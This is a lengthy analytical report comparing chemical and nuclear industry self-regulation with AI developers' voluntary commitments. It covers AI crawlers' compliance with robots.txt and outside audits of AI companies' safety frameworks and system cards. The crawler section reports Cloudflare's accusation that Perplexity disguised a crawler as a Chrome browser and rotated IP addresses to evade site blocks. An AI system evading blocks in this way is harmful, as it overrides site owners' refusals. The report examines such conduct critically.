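### Responsible Care

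In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry suffered, because most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. In 1989 its main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all members had to adopt.

The programme had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but it left members to set their own targets. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company that used less office paper could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste. Members assessed their own progress each year, with no outside check. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote in 2000, it had never expelled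 a member for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, as were companies that polluted more than others in their sector. They found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster. In one analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time.

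The first of those comparisons may be unfair to the programme, because companies that found it hard to cut pollution may have joined to get help. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using facts about a company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join but should not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. This works only if cleaner methods do not spread between a company's plants.

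With this correction, members' plants still did not reduce pollution compared with similar plants outside the programme. In several analyses, their air pollution was 7–9% higher after adjusting for toxicity and number of employees. The average plant was cutting this adjusted pollution by 6% a year, so joining would have cancelled out more than a year of progress. These results cover the years up to 2001, before the programme required outside certification.

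The best evidence in the programme's favour is about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found that participation reduced accidents. Both findings can be true, because an explosion can destroy the company's own plant and kill its workers, which gives it good reason to use safety advice from other members, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on people outside the company.

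### The nuclear operators' institute

The most favourable example of self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear companies founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, regularly inspect every plant and rate its performance. The companies' chief executives see one another's ratings, and a poor rating can raise a company's insurance costs.

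| | Responsible Care before outside certification | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | Visiting teams inspect each plant |
| Sanctions | Expulsion was possible but unused | Pressure from other chief executives, higher insurance costs, referral to the regulator |
| Cost of another company's accident | Damage to the industry's reputation | Damage to reputation and a share of the compensation |
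| Regulator | Enforced pollution laws, not the codes | Can shut a plant down |

The shared compensation comes from federal law, which requires every other reactor operator to contribute if an accident costs more than the responsible operator's insurance covers. This gives operators a financial reason to care about a badly run plant elsewhere in the country. It addresses the problem described in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), in which one company's failure often harms the whole industry and each company is tempted to leave the effort to others.

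The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes INPO's criticism harder to ignore. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and the commission then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

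INPO's contribution to the industry's later safety record is hard to measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly all companies tend to join such programmes at the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO and government regulators still missed some problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

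### Codes of ethics and "ethics washing"

Self-regulation also depends on whether written principles affect the people who do the work. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short ethical scenarios. Only some participants first saw the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading professional body. The code made no significant difference to their answers.

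The experiment used a brief reminder and hypothetical choices, with no training, colleagues or penalty for breaking the code. It was also too small to rule out an effect as slight as the one Huber and colleagues found. Still, it is good evidence that a code has little effect when employees simply read it.

In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt explained why ethical principles might be more effective in medicine than in AI. Doctors share the aim of helping patients and have a duty to put them first. They also have a long professional tradition, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and courts and licensing bodies that can punish misconduct. Mittelstadt argued that AI developers lack all of these. An engineer's employer may have interests that conflict with those of the people its product affects, and the engineer has no professional licence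 that can be revoked.

Elizabeth Seger (2022) replied in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* that principles are valuable mainly for their influence on a field's culture, not as direct guidance for design. That is plausible, but the influence would take years to observe, and a short experiment would miss it. Some of the four gaps can also be closed. California's fines for companies that break their own safety frameworks already provide a little of the missing accountability, though not for individual engineers.

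Critics accuse a company of "ethics washing" when they think it has announced ethical commitments to improve its image or avoid regulation, without intending to change what it does. Because the charge is about motive, showing that a code failed is not enough to prove it. In McNamara's experiment, for example, the code had no detectable effect even though the developers did not deceive anyone.

Internal documents are the most direct evidence of whether a company adopted a voluntary code only for publicity. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite research by Michael Givel, who used previously confidential industry papers to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Without such papers, critics have to rely on conduct. Their case would be stronger if a company made no changes after signing, gave the staff responsible no power over products, or cited its code while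 lobbying against a law with the same requirements. Delaying a launch or giving an outside inspector real access would weaken their case, because a company that only wanted good publicity would avoid both.

A few companies that sign a code only for appearances can also damage it for those that take it seriously. Once every company has signed the same document, outsiders find it harder to tell which ones are making an effort, an effect King and Lenox call a "smoke screen".

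### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

The laboratory results transfer least to AI companies. They concern individuals making quick decisions for small sums, while an AI company's decisions pass through managers, lawyers and boards, with billions of dollars at stake. The experiments also leave out selection, in which careful companies may lose customers and investors to careless ones, so average conduct can get worse even if nobody's morals change. The small effect that Huber and colleagues found is therefore a reason to doubt that competition corrupts people, but only weak evidence that competition between AI companies is harmless. The Zurich finding on repetition is more suggestive, because a company that launches ten models has ten chances to make an exception to its ethical norms, and its worst decision may matter more than its typical one.

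The inspection studies involve real businesses, but the customers of those businesses wanted the misconduct. AI customers mostly want reliable products, and developers can compete on price and ability as well as leniency. The comparison is closer for safeguards that annoy users and protect other people, such as a filter that sometimes blocks harmless questions about biology. It is closest for firms that test AI models, which will be in much the same position as the garages if developers can choose and pay their own evaluators.

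The Chilean evidence also differs from the race models on the effect of adding competitors. In those models, extra teams usually add danger. If AI followed the Chilean pattern, most of the damage would have come when a dominant company first faced a serious rival, and another entrant now would change little. Google's hurried launch of Bard fits this pattern, but one case is not enough to establish it.

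Shleifer's account of competition for investors fits companies such as OpenAI, which has relied on raising money to cover its losses. It fits Google less well, because Google had large profits from its other products when it launched Bard and could have afforded to wait. Profits evidently do not guarantee caution when a company fears for its main business.

Responsible Care is the closest match to the voluntary safety frameworks. In both, companies promise to follow a process, set their own limits and mostly report on themselves. Its record suggests that such frameworks will do more to prevent accidents that hurt the developer than harms that fall on others. AI developers have some advantages over the chemical companies. There are far fewer of them, which makes it easier to notice one that is not doing its share, and journalists and researchers examine each major release.

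INPO had backing that the AI frameworks lack. AI developers have no duty to help pay for one another's accidents, and an industry inspectorate in the United States could not turn to a federal regulator with the power to shut down a dangerous model. The commercial difference would be harder to remove. In INPO's early years, most US nuclear operators were regional monopolies whose prices the states regulated. A company that closed a reactor for repairs lost money, but its customers could not switch to another supplier. An AI developer that withdraws a model for a month may lose many of its customers to a rival.

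## Whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt

A site's robots.txt file lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid. Website owners can see in their logs which programs visited and which pages they downloaded, so robots.txt is one of the few voluntary standards on which outsiders can measure AI companies' conduct directly. Search engines gave up very little by obeying it, but AI developers that do so may lose training data or the source for an answer.

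### How the file works

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and downloads their contents. Before doing so, it should fetch robots.txt from the site's main address and look for rules that apply to it. A short file might read:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

Under these rules, GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, should stay off the whole site. OAI-SearchBot, which indexes pages for ChatGPT's search results, may go anywhere, including the drafts folder, because a crawler with its own rules ignores the general ones marked with an asterisk. All other crawlers should avoid only the drafts folder.

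A robots.txt file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it, and a crawler can also give a false name. Martijn Koster, a Dutch software developer, proposed the format to a mailing list in 1994, according to Zyte's *75% of the web uses robots.txt*, and it remained an informal convention until the IETF published it as RFC 9309 in 2022. Even the RFC describes the rules as "not a form of access authorization", as quoted in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026).

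Search engines had several reasons to respect robots.txt anyway. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) points out that the file kept crawlers from overloading websites and steered them away from useless pages, such as calendars that generate endless links. Obeying the file also gave site owners less reason to sabotage the crawlers. Above all, both sides gained, because a search engine needed pages to list and most websites wanted the visitors it sent.

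### What AI changed

AI companies crawl the web for three purposes, and OpenAI and Anthropic use a separate name for each.

| Company | Collecting training data | Indexing pages for AI search | Fetching a page at a user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity | None listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |

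(Google works differently. Site owners can use the name Google-Extended to refuse some AI uses of their pages, but Googlebot collects the pages either way.)

A training crawler copies a page without sending it visitors. AI answers can link to their sources, but few people follow the links. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded the Google searches of 900 American adults. According to *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a successor to robots.txt, they clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary only 1% of the time. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference, which may arise partly because Google shows them mostly for questions with short answers.

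A company can obey robots.txt and still send websites very few visitors. Anthropic says all three of its crawlers obey it. Yet in early 2026 ClaudeBot crawled 20,583 pages for every visitor Anthropic referred, according to TechnologyChecker's *We Analyzed robots.txt Across Cloudflare's Network* (2026). The data came from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains and sells tools for blocking bots.

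Many site owners responded by tightening their rules. Longpre and colleagues, working as the Data Provenance Initiative, used archived files to trace the rules of 14,000 domains that had supplied text to three public training datasets. They counted text as restricted if its domain completely barred at least one of the AI-related crawlers they tracked. Across the full datasets, the share of restricted text rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% in April 2024. Among the largest and most important domains, it rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year.

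Site owners restricted some developers more than others. In one dataset, the top domains barred OpenAI from 25.9% of their text but Meta from only 4.1%, so obeying robots.txt would have deprived OpenAI of far more text.

By 2026, restrictions on AI crawlers depended heavily on the kind of site. Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, found in *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) that 12.7% of top sites barred AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% barred all bots. Mehri and colleagues, whose company measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, found that restrictions were much rarer at 569 start-ups in October 2026, where 3.2% barred a training crawler and 0.5% barred an AI search crawler.

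Start-ups want people to find them, and blocking AI crawlers can reduce a site's traffic. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking the crawlers, as PPC Land (2026) reported.

### Which crawlers comply

The best independent evidence comes from two university teams. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) set up their own websites and watched which crawlers obeyed robots.txt. They could determine whether eight of the named AI crawlers they studied complied. Seven did, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta and OpenAI, and ByteDance's Bytespider did not.

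For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the robots.txt rules on one busy university website every two weeks. They started with the site's normal file, then asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, then allowed most of them into only one section, and finally banned most of them entirely. The table shows the share of each crawler's requests that kept to the two strictest sets of rules.

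| Crawler | Main purpose | One section allowed | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Training | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Training | 31% | 100% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Training | 0% | 3% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | AI search | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | AI search | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot (Apple) | AI search | 44% | 4% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | User requests | 13% | 100% |

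Kim and colleagues concluded that bots comply less as rules get stricter. Average compliance fell from 62% for a 30-second delay between pages to 26% for a total ban, but many bots had already waited that long before being asked. The averages also include anonymous scraping tools. Crawlers from Anthropic, Amazon and OpenAI all obeyed the total ban, which is the rule that matters most to site owners who want to keep AI companies out.

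Some of the low compliance figures may not reflect a decision to disobey. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked robots.txt again within a week, so a crawler could break a new rule because it was using an old copy. Impostors also use the names of well-known crawlers. Either problem might explain why Applebot complied in one study and failed badly in the other.

Companies that monitor web traffic have larger samples, but they also have a commercial interest in the results. TollBit (2025) reported that 13.26% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. TollBit helps publishers charge AI companies for access, and its paywall is worth more if bots ignore robots.txt. *The Agentic Web Index* reports 98.5% compliance across more than 5,000 websites, but its publisher, Known Agents, sells a service that writes robots.txt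 files automatically, which is worth more if bots follow them.

The two figures are less contradictory than they look. Known Agents counts all kinds of bots, and AI-related ones make up 28% of the bot traffic it sees. If its 98.5% compliance rate covers all of that traffic and AI bots committed every violation, about 5% of their visits violated robots.txt. Another difference is that TollBit's customers are publishers, whose articles AI companies particularly want. Neither company can reliably count scrapers that pass for human visitors.

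### Cloudflare and Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare publicly accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, of disguising its crawlers. Customers had complained that Perplexity still reached their pages after they had barred it in robots.txt and blocked its declared crawlers. Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe Cloudflare's test in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, banned all bots from them, and asked Perplexity about their contents, and Perplexity gave detailed answers.

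Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, a second one visited, identifying itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and switching between IP addresses. Cloudflare attributed 3–6 million requests a day to this undeclared crawler, on top of 20–25 million from the declared one, and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. It ran the same test on ChatGPT, which read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

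Perplexity's spokesperson called the post a "sales pitch" and said that its screenshots showed no access to content and that the bot "isn't even ours", according to CyberScoop. In a longer reply that PC Gamer quoted, Perplexity said that Cloudflare might have mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, an outside service, for Perplexity's own, and that it sent BrowserBase fewer than 45,000 requests a day. If so, Perplexity was responsible for at most 1.5% of the hidden traffic.

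The BrowserBase explanation could greatly reduce the scale of the accusation, but it does not account for how Perplexity could describe pages on the new domains. The companies contradict each other on that point. Cloudflare had a product to promote, as Perplexity said, but its test was simple enough that others could have repeated it at the time.

### Pages fetched for a user

Perplexity also argued that an assistant answering a question is not crawling. Browsers don't check robots.txt when a person opens a page, so an assistant that opens the page for that person arguably shouldn't have to either. But a person using a browser sees the site owner's advertisements and subscription offer, while a person using an assistant may not.

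OpenAI has moved towards Perplexity's position. On 9 December 2025 it removed the statement that ChatGPT-User follows robots.txt from its documentation, where it now warns that the rules may not apply because a user starts the request. Google adopted a similar position in March 2026 for its own user-requested fetchers. Anthropic, by contrast, confirmed in February 2026 that Claude-User respects the file, which means its assistant can read fewer pages than a rival that ignores the rules.

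TollBit's figures for the first half of 2026 suggest that OpenAI's change had an effect. ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had barred it. About 15% of all the AI page fetchers that TollBit identified in Europe reached forbidden pages. This is a share of fetchers, so it can't be compared with the 2025 figures, which measured requests. TollBit counts every such visit as a violation, whether or not the operator has promised to obey robots.txt.

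The timing is not proof, since ChatGPT-User had already done poorly on one of Kim and colleagues' rules. OpenAI had also weakened its promise beforehand, so these visits did not break it.

The exception matters more as AI companies shift from collecting training data to answering questions. Training crawls fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while fetches for AI answers rose by about 33%, according to TollBit data in TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. Training is still the larger activity, at 67.5% of AI traffic, according to figures from the cybersecurity firm HUMAN Security that Fortune (2026) published in July.

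### Blocking, payment and new standards

A network such as Cloudflare's can refuse a crawler's requests, which robots.txt cannot do. Cloudflare introduced a system for blocking AI crawlers in July 2025, and by August over 2.5 million websites were using its tools to refuse AI training.

Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has blocked training crawlers and user-requested fetchers by default on pages with advertisements, though only for domains that are new to its service. It still allows search crawlers, but applies the stricter rule to any crawler that serves both search and training. A customer that blocks training can therefore block Googlebot too, which gives Google a reason to use separate crawlers for search and training.

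Ways to pay publishers are developing alongside ways to block crawlers. Cloudflare first planned to let sites charge for each crawl, then moved in July 2026 towards paying publishers when an AI company uses their content in an answer. Under that arrangement, a page crawled once could earn money many times.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), an industry specification that reached version 1.0 in December 2025, lets a site owner use robots.txt to point crawlers to licence terms, such as a fee per crawl or per answer. A crawler can ignore those terms as easily as it can ignore a ban, so RSL also needs networks to block crawlers that don't comply or courts to enforce the terms.

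Since early 2025, the IETF has been working on a shared vocabulary that site owners could use to state their preferences about AI uses of their content, either in robots.txt or in the information a server sends with each page. The working group failed to agree on an earlier draft, and its chairs then proposed dropping the most contentious terms, according to an IETF summary. The group had aimed to finish in August 2026, but that month Keller and Thomson (2026) published a new draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, and the companion draft on how to attach the vocabulary to content had expired. The system was still only a specification in early October, according to Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage*. The group is not designing a way to enforce the preferences.

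Cloudflare has introduced its own version, a "Content-Signal" line that states whether a site allows its content to be used for search, AI answers and training. Mehri and colleagues found the line on 26 of the 569 start-up sites they studied. As with MCP, one company's design is already in use while the formal standards body is still drafting its own.

### What the courts have decided

In the United States, ignoring robots.txt has no settled legal consequence. The publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that GPTBot had ignored its robots.txt and so broken a law against bypassing technical controls on copyrighted works. A federal judge in New York dismissed that claim on 15 December 2025, comparing the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. Three days later the judge refused to let Ziff Davis revise the claim, in an order reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge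 Stein on robots.txt* (2025).

The ruling is narrow. Goldman explains in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* that it interprets only one statute and leaves open whether a crawler that ignores the file could be trespassing or breaking computer-misuse law. The ruling also depended on the fact that a crawler can get past robots.txt without doing anything special. A site owner might have a stronger case against a crawler that disguised itself to evade a real block, as Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing.

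Robots.txt carries more legal weight in the EU. The EU's 2019 copyright directive generally lets companies mine online works that they can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved that right, which site owners can do through robots.txt. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice also promise to follow robots.txt when they crawl for training data. The promise doesn't cover pages that an assistant fetches for a user.

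## What audits of AI companies' promises found

Outsiders have no independent records of how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities or guards their weights, so they mostly judge those promises by what the company publishes. Several teams have scored companies this way, and most scores are low. However, the scores measure different things, and a low score does not always mean a company broke a promise.

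### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed whether companies had kept the 2023 White House commitments. They scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024, on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the eight commitments. Two researchers separately scored every company, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

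A company earned a point only if its public documents showed that it had done what the phrase described. A zero could therefore mean that the company broke the promise, or that it kept the promise and never wrote about it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything.

One indicator covers a promise to "empower" trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. The commitments do not define "empower", so the researchers passed a company only if it identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Both said they made the team's assessments part of the pre-launch process and let the team use a full range of tools to block malicious users. The disputed review of Google's Bard suggests that a formal role in launches does not guarantee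 influence over them.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13%). The average was about 53%, though the summaries of different versions of the paper give 52%, 53% and 54%. On average, companies had publicly shown that they kept about half of what they promised, but they did not necessarily break the rest of their promises.

Companies scored worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9% in one place, but that does not fit the individual scores.) The three indicators covered cybersecurity, detecting insider threats and limiting which staff could access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two, and no company met all three.

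Some of those zeros have innocent explanations. A company may withhold details of its defences to avoid helping thieves, and a few signatories hardly develop models. But at least one company met each indicator, so it must be possible to disclose something about each practice without revealing too much.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Signing early probably explains little of this gap. The six highest scorers were all July signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The seventh July signatory, Inflection, was not a member and scored 36.7%, well below the September average. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better suited the first group's business.

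Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the study cannot show how much the commitments changed their behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they did to meet each commitment.

### What the safety frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI examined how much companies promise in their safety frameworks, not whether they keep those promises. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them and reduces them, and who is responsible. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% if it meets the highest standard. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

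Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. METR had found all nine of its elements in Microsoft's framework, but Microsoft also scored only 18%, because a framework can cover every topic without committing the company to much.

These scores are low partly because SaferAI deliberately chose a demanding standard. AI companies have had only a few years to develop their methods, while nuclear operators and airlines have had decades, so it would be unfair to conclude from the 18% alone that AI companies are ignoring things they know how to do.

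The researchers therefore also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice that any of the 12 had written down for each criterion. Suppose there were only two criteria, with equal weight. If one company scored 75% on audits and 10% on pausing, and another scored 10% and 50%, their averages would be 42.5% and 30%. A company that copied the better practice on each would score 62.5%. With the real criteria and weights, the result was 54%, three times the median.

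A typical company could gain 36 points by copying commitments that its competitors have already published, so it can't easily claim that no company in the industry can make them. Gaining the remaining 46 points needed for a full score would require better commitments than any of the 12 companies has made. In governance, the median score was 20%, and a company that copied the best practices would score 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

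A commitment copied from one company may not suit another, and a company could gain many of these points by changing its wording without changing what it does. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

On some criteria, the companies had very little to copy from one another. Every company scored 10% or less on looking for kinds of danger not already on its list, and below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

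### Who missed the Seoul deadline

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a framework by February 2025. Stelling and colleagues name six that had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI. Another 12 have frameworks, which leaves two of the 20 signatories. One of those two, Samsung, is not on METR's list of published frameworks.

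This is one of the clearest broken promises, because the commitment had a deadline and anyone can check whether a company has published its framework. In July 2026, more than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published one either, but they never signed the Seoul text.

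### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Twice a year it grades leading AI companies on much more than their promises. Its Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. "Existential safety" means how well a company is preparing for extreme risks from future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

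The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best. The experts included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing. The institute averaged their grades for each of the six areas, then averaged those six results.

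| Company | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 | Existential safety, 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | No |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | No |

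Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute had also added two indicators since the winter, on military work and on serious incidents, so the two editions don't measure quite the same thing.

The institute's own views affect the grades. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company could reject that statement and still be careful with its models. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey. If all indicators within an area counted equally, these two would make up only about 3% of the overall grade.

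The existential safety grades matter more, since they make up a sixth of the total and no company scored above D+. Readers who think such risks are remote may want to ignore that column. Mistral would still do badly without it, because it also failed in four of the other five areas.

Each reviewer decided how to weigh the indicators within each area. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. The panel also faulted Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI for weakening their pause commitments.

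### Transparency about the models themselves

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they tell the public about their main model. The indicators cover how the company built the model (including its training data and energy use), what the model can do, and how people use it. A company earns a point for disclosing a fact, even if the fact is unflattering.

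The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. From 2024 to 2025, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14.

Companies changed less than the fall in scores suggests, because the researchers replaced the indicators in 2025 and made several of them stricter. Companies that prepare their own reports also score considerably higher. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit one in 2025, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

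The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from an excellent one. The top three companies (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses.

### Late and missing system cards

In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a system card. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this violated Google's public commitments. Google described the release as experimental and published a card some weeks later.

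Gemini 2.5 Pro was easily powerful enough for the White House commitment to report on new models to apply. Whether Google broke its promise therefore depends on whether an experimental release counts, and the public was already using the model.

The following month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate one. OpenAI had better grounds for leaving out the card, because GPT-4.1 was not its most powerful model, although it beat some rival models at programming. Still, each company can define "frontier model" for itself, and so can decide which of its models need a card.

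In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a card. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI said it had evaluated the model internally. Internal evaluation would not excuse the missing card, because xAI had committed in its framework to share its evaluation results, as Stelling and colleagues point out.

A less obvious gap concerns the more expensive "Pro" versions of OpenAI's models. In March 2026 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking but none for GPT-5.4 Pro. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that Pro was probably the world's best system for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including some biological research. They later added a correction saying that Pro was probably the same model with more computing power behind each answer, and that OpenAI had been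 leaving such versions out of its system cards since at least o3-pro.

One commenter thought OpenAI's reasoning was that if a model is safe to release, so is software that runs it several times and picks the best answer. This makes sense for a model far below any danger threshold, but less so for one just below, because the extra computing power might push it over. OpenAI seems to have recognised this when it tested GPT-5 Pro on biology because the ordinary version of GPT-5 was already close to its "High" threshold.

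Companies still publish model cards despite these gaps. OpenAI published one for GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) found that most new models came with some mixture of test results and safety documents, but that companies often ran different tests, or different versions of the same test.

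A company can also publish a card on time and still give a misleading impression. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes an outside review of one of Anthropic's 2026 cards. The reviewers found that Anthropic reported that its model had become less safe in some respects, but without emphasis, under a reassuring headline. They saw a similar problem in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Scoring systems that only check whether a document exists would not detect this.

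Even a legal duty does not guarantee publication. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The omission may be lawful if Sol is based on Luna.

### What the scores can miss

All of these assessments depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, so a careful company that publishes little will score badly, and a careless one may score well if its documents are well written. The Future of Life Institute does not try to assess how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that developers increasingly share information privately, so governments may be learning more even as public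 scores fall.

Vague promises are also easy to keep. All 16 White House signatories earned a point for joining a forum for sharing information, because they all belonged to a consortium that the US government had set up. Only seven earned the next point, for belonging to a forum that actually shares information about risks. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did other things that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

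They also had two ways of scoring promises that did not apply to a company. Companies with no image or audio models got full marks for watermarking, worth four of the 30 points, which raised the average. Companies that hardly develop models got no such allowance on the security of model weights, which lowered the average.

Any total also depends on how scorers weight each item. In Wang and colleagues' study, public reporting accounts for seven indicators and the security of model weights for three, so thorough reporting counts for more than twice as much as preventing theft. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it also counted safety research and other work outside the frameworks. Neither ranking is wrong, but either one alone could easily mislead readers about Meta.

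Mistral objects that indexes of this kind penalise open models, whose weights anyone can download. It has a point about some indicators. For example, the Future of Life Institute asks whether a developer prevents people from training a model to drop its safeguards, which is very hard to do once they have the weights. But the danger is real, so this may be a fair criticism of open models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models also did worst in a separate project that examines how models behave as autonomous agents.

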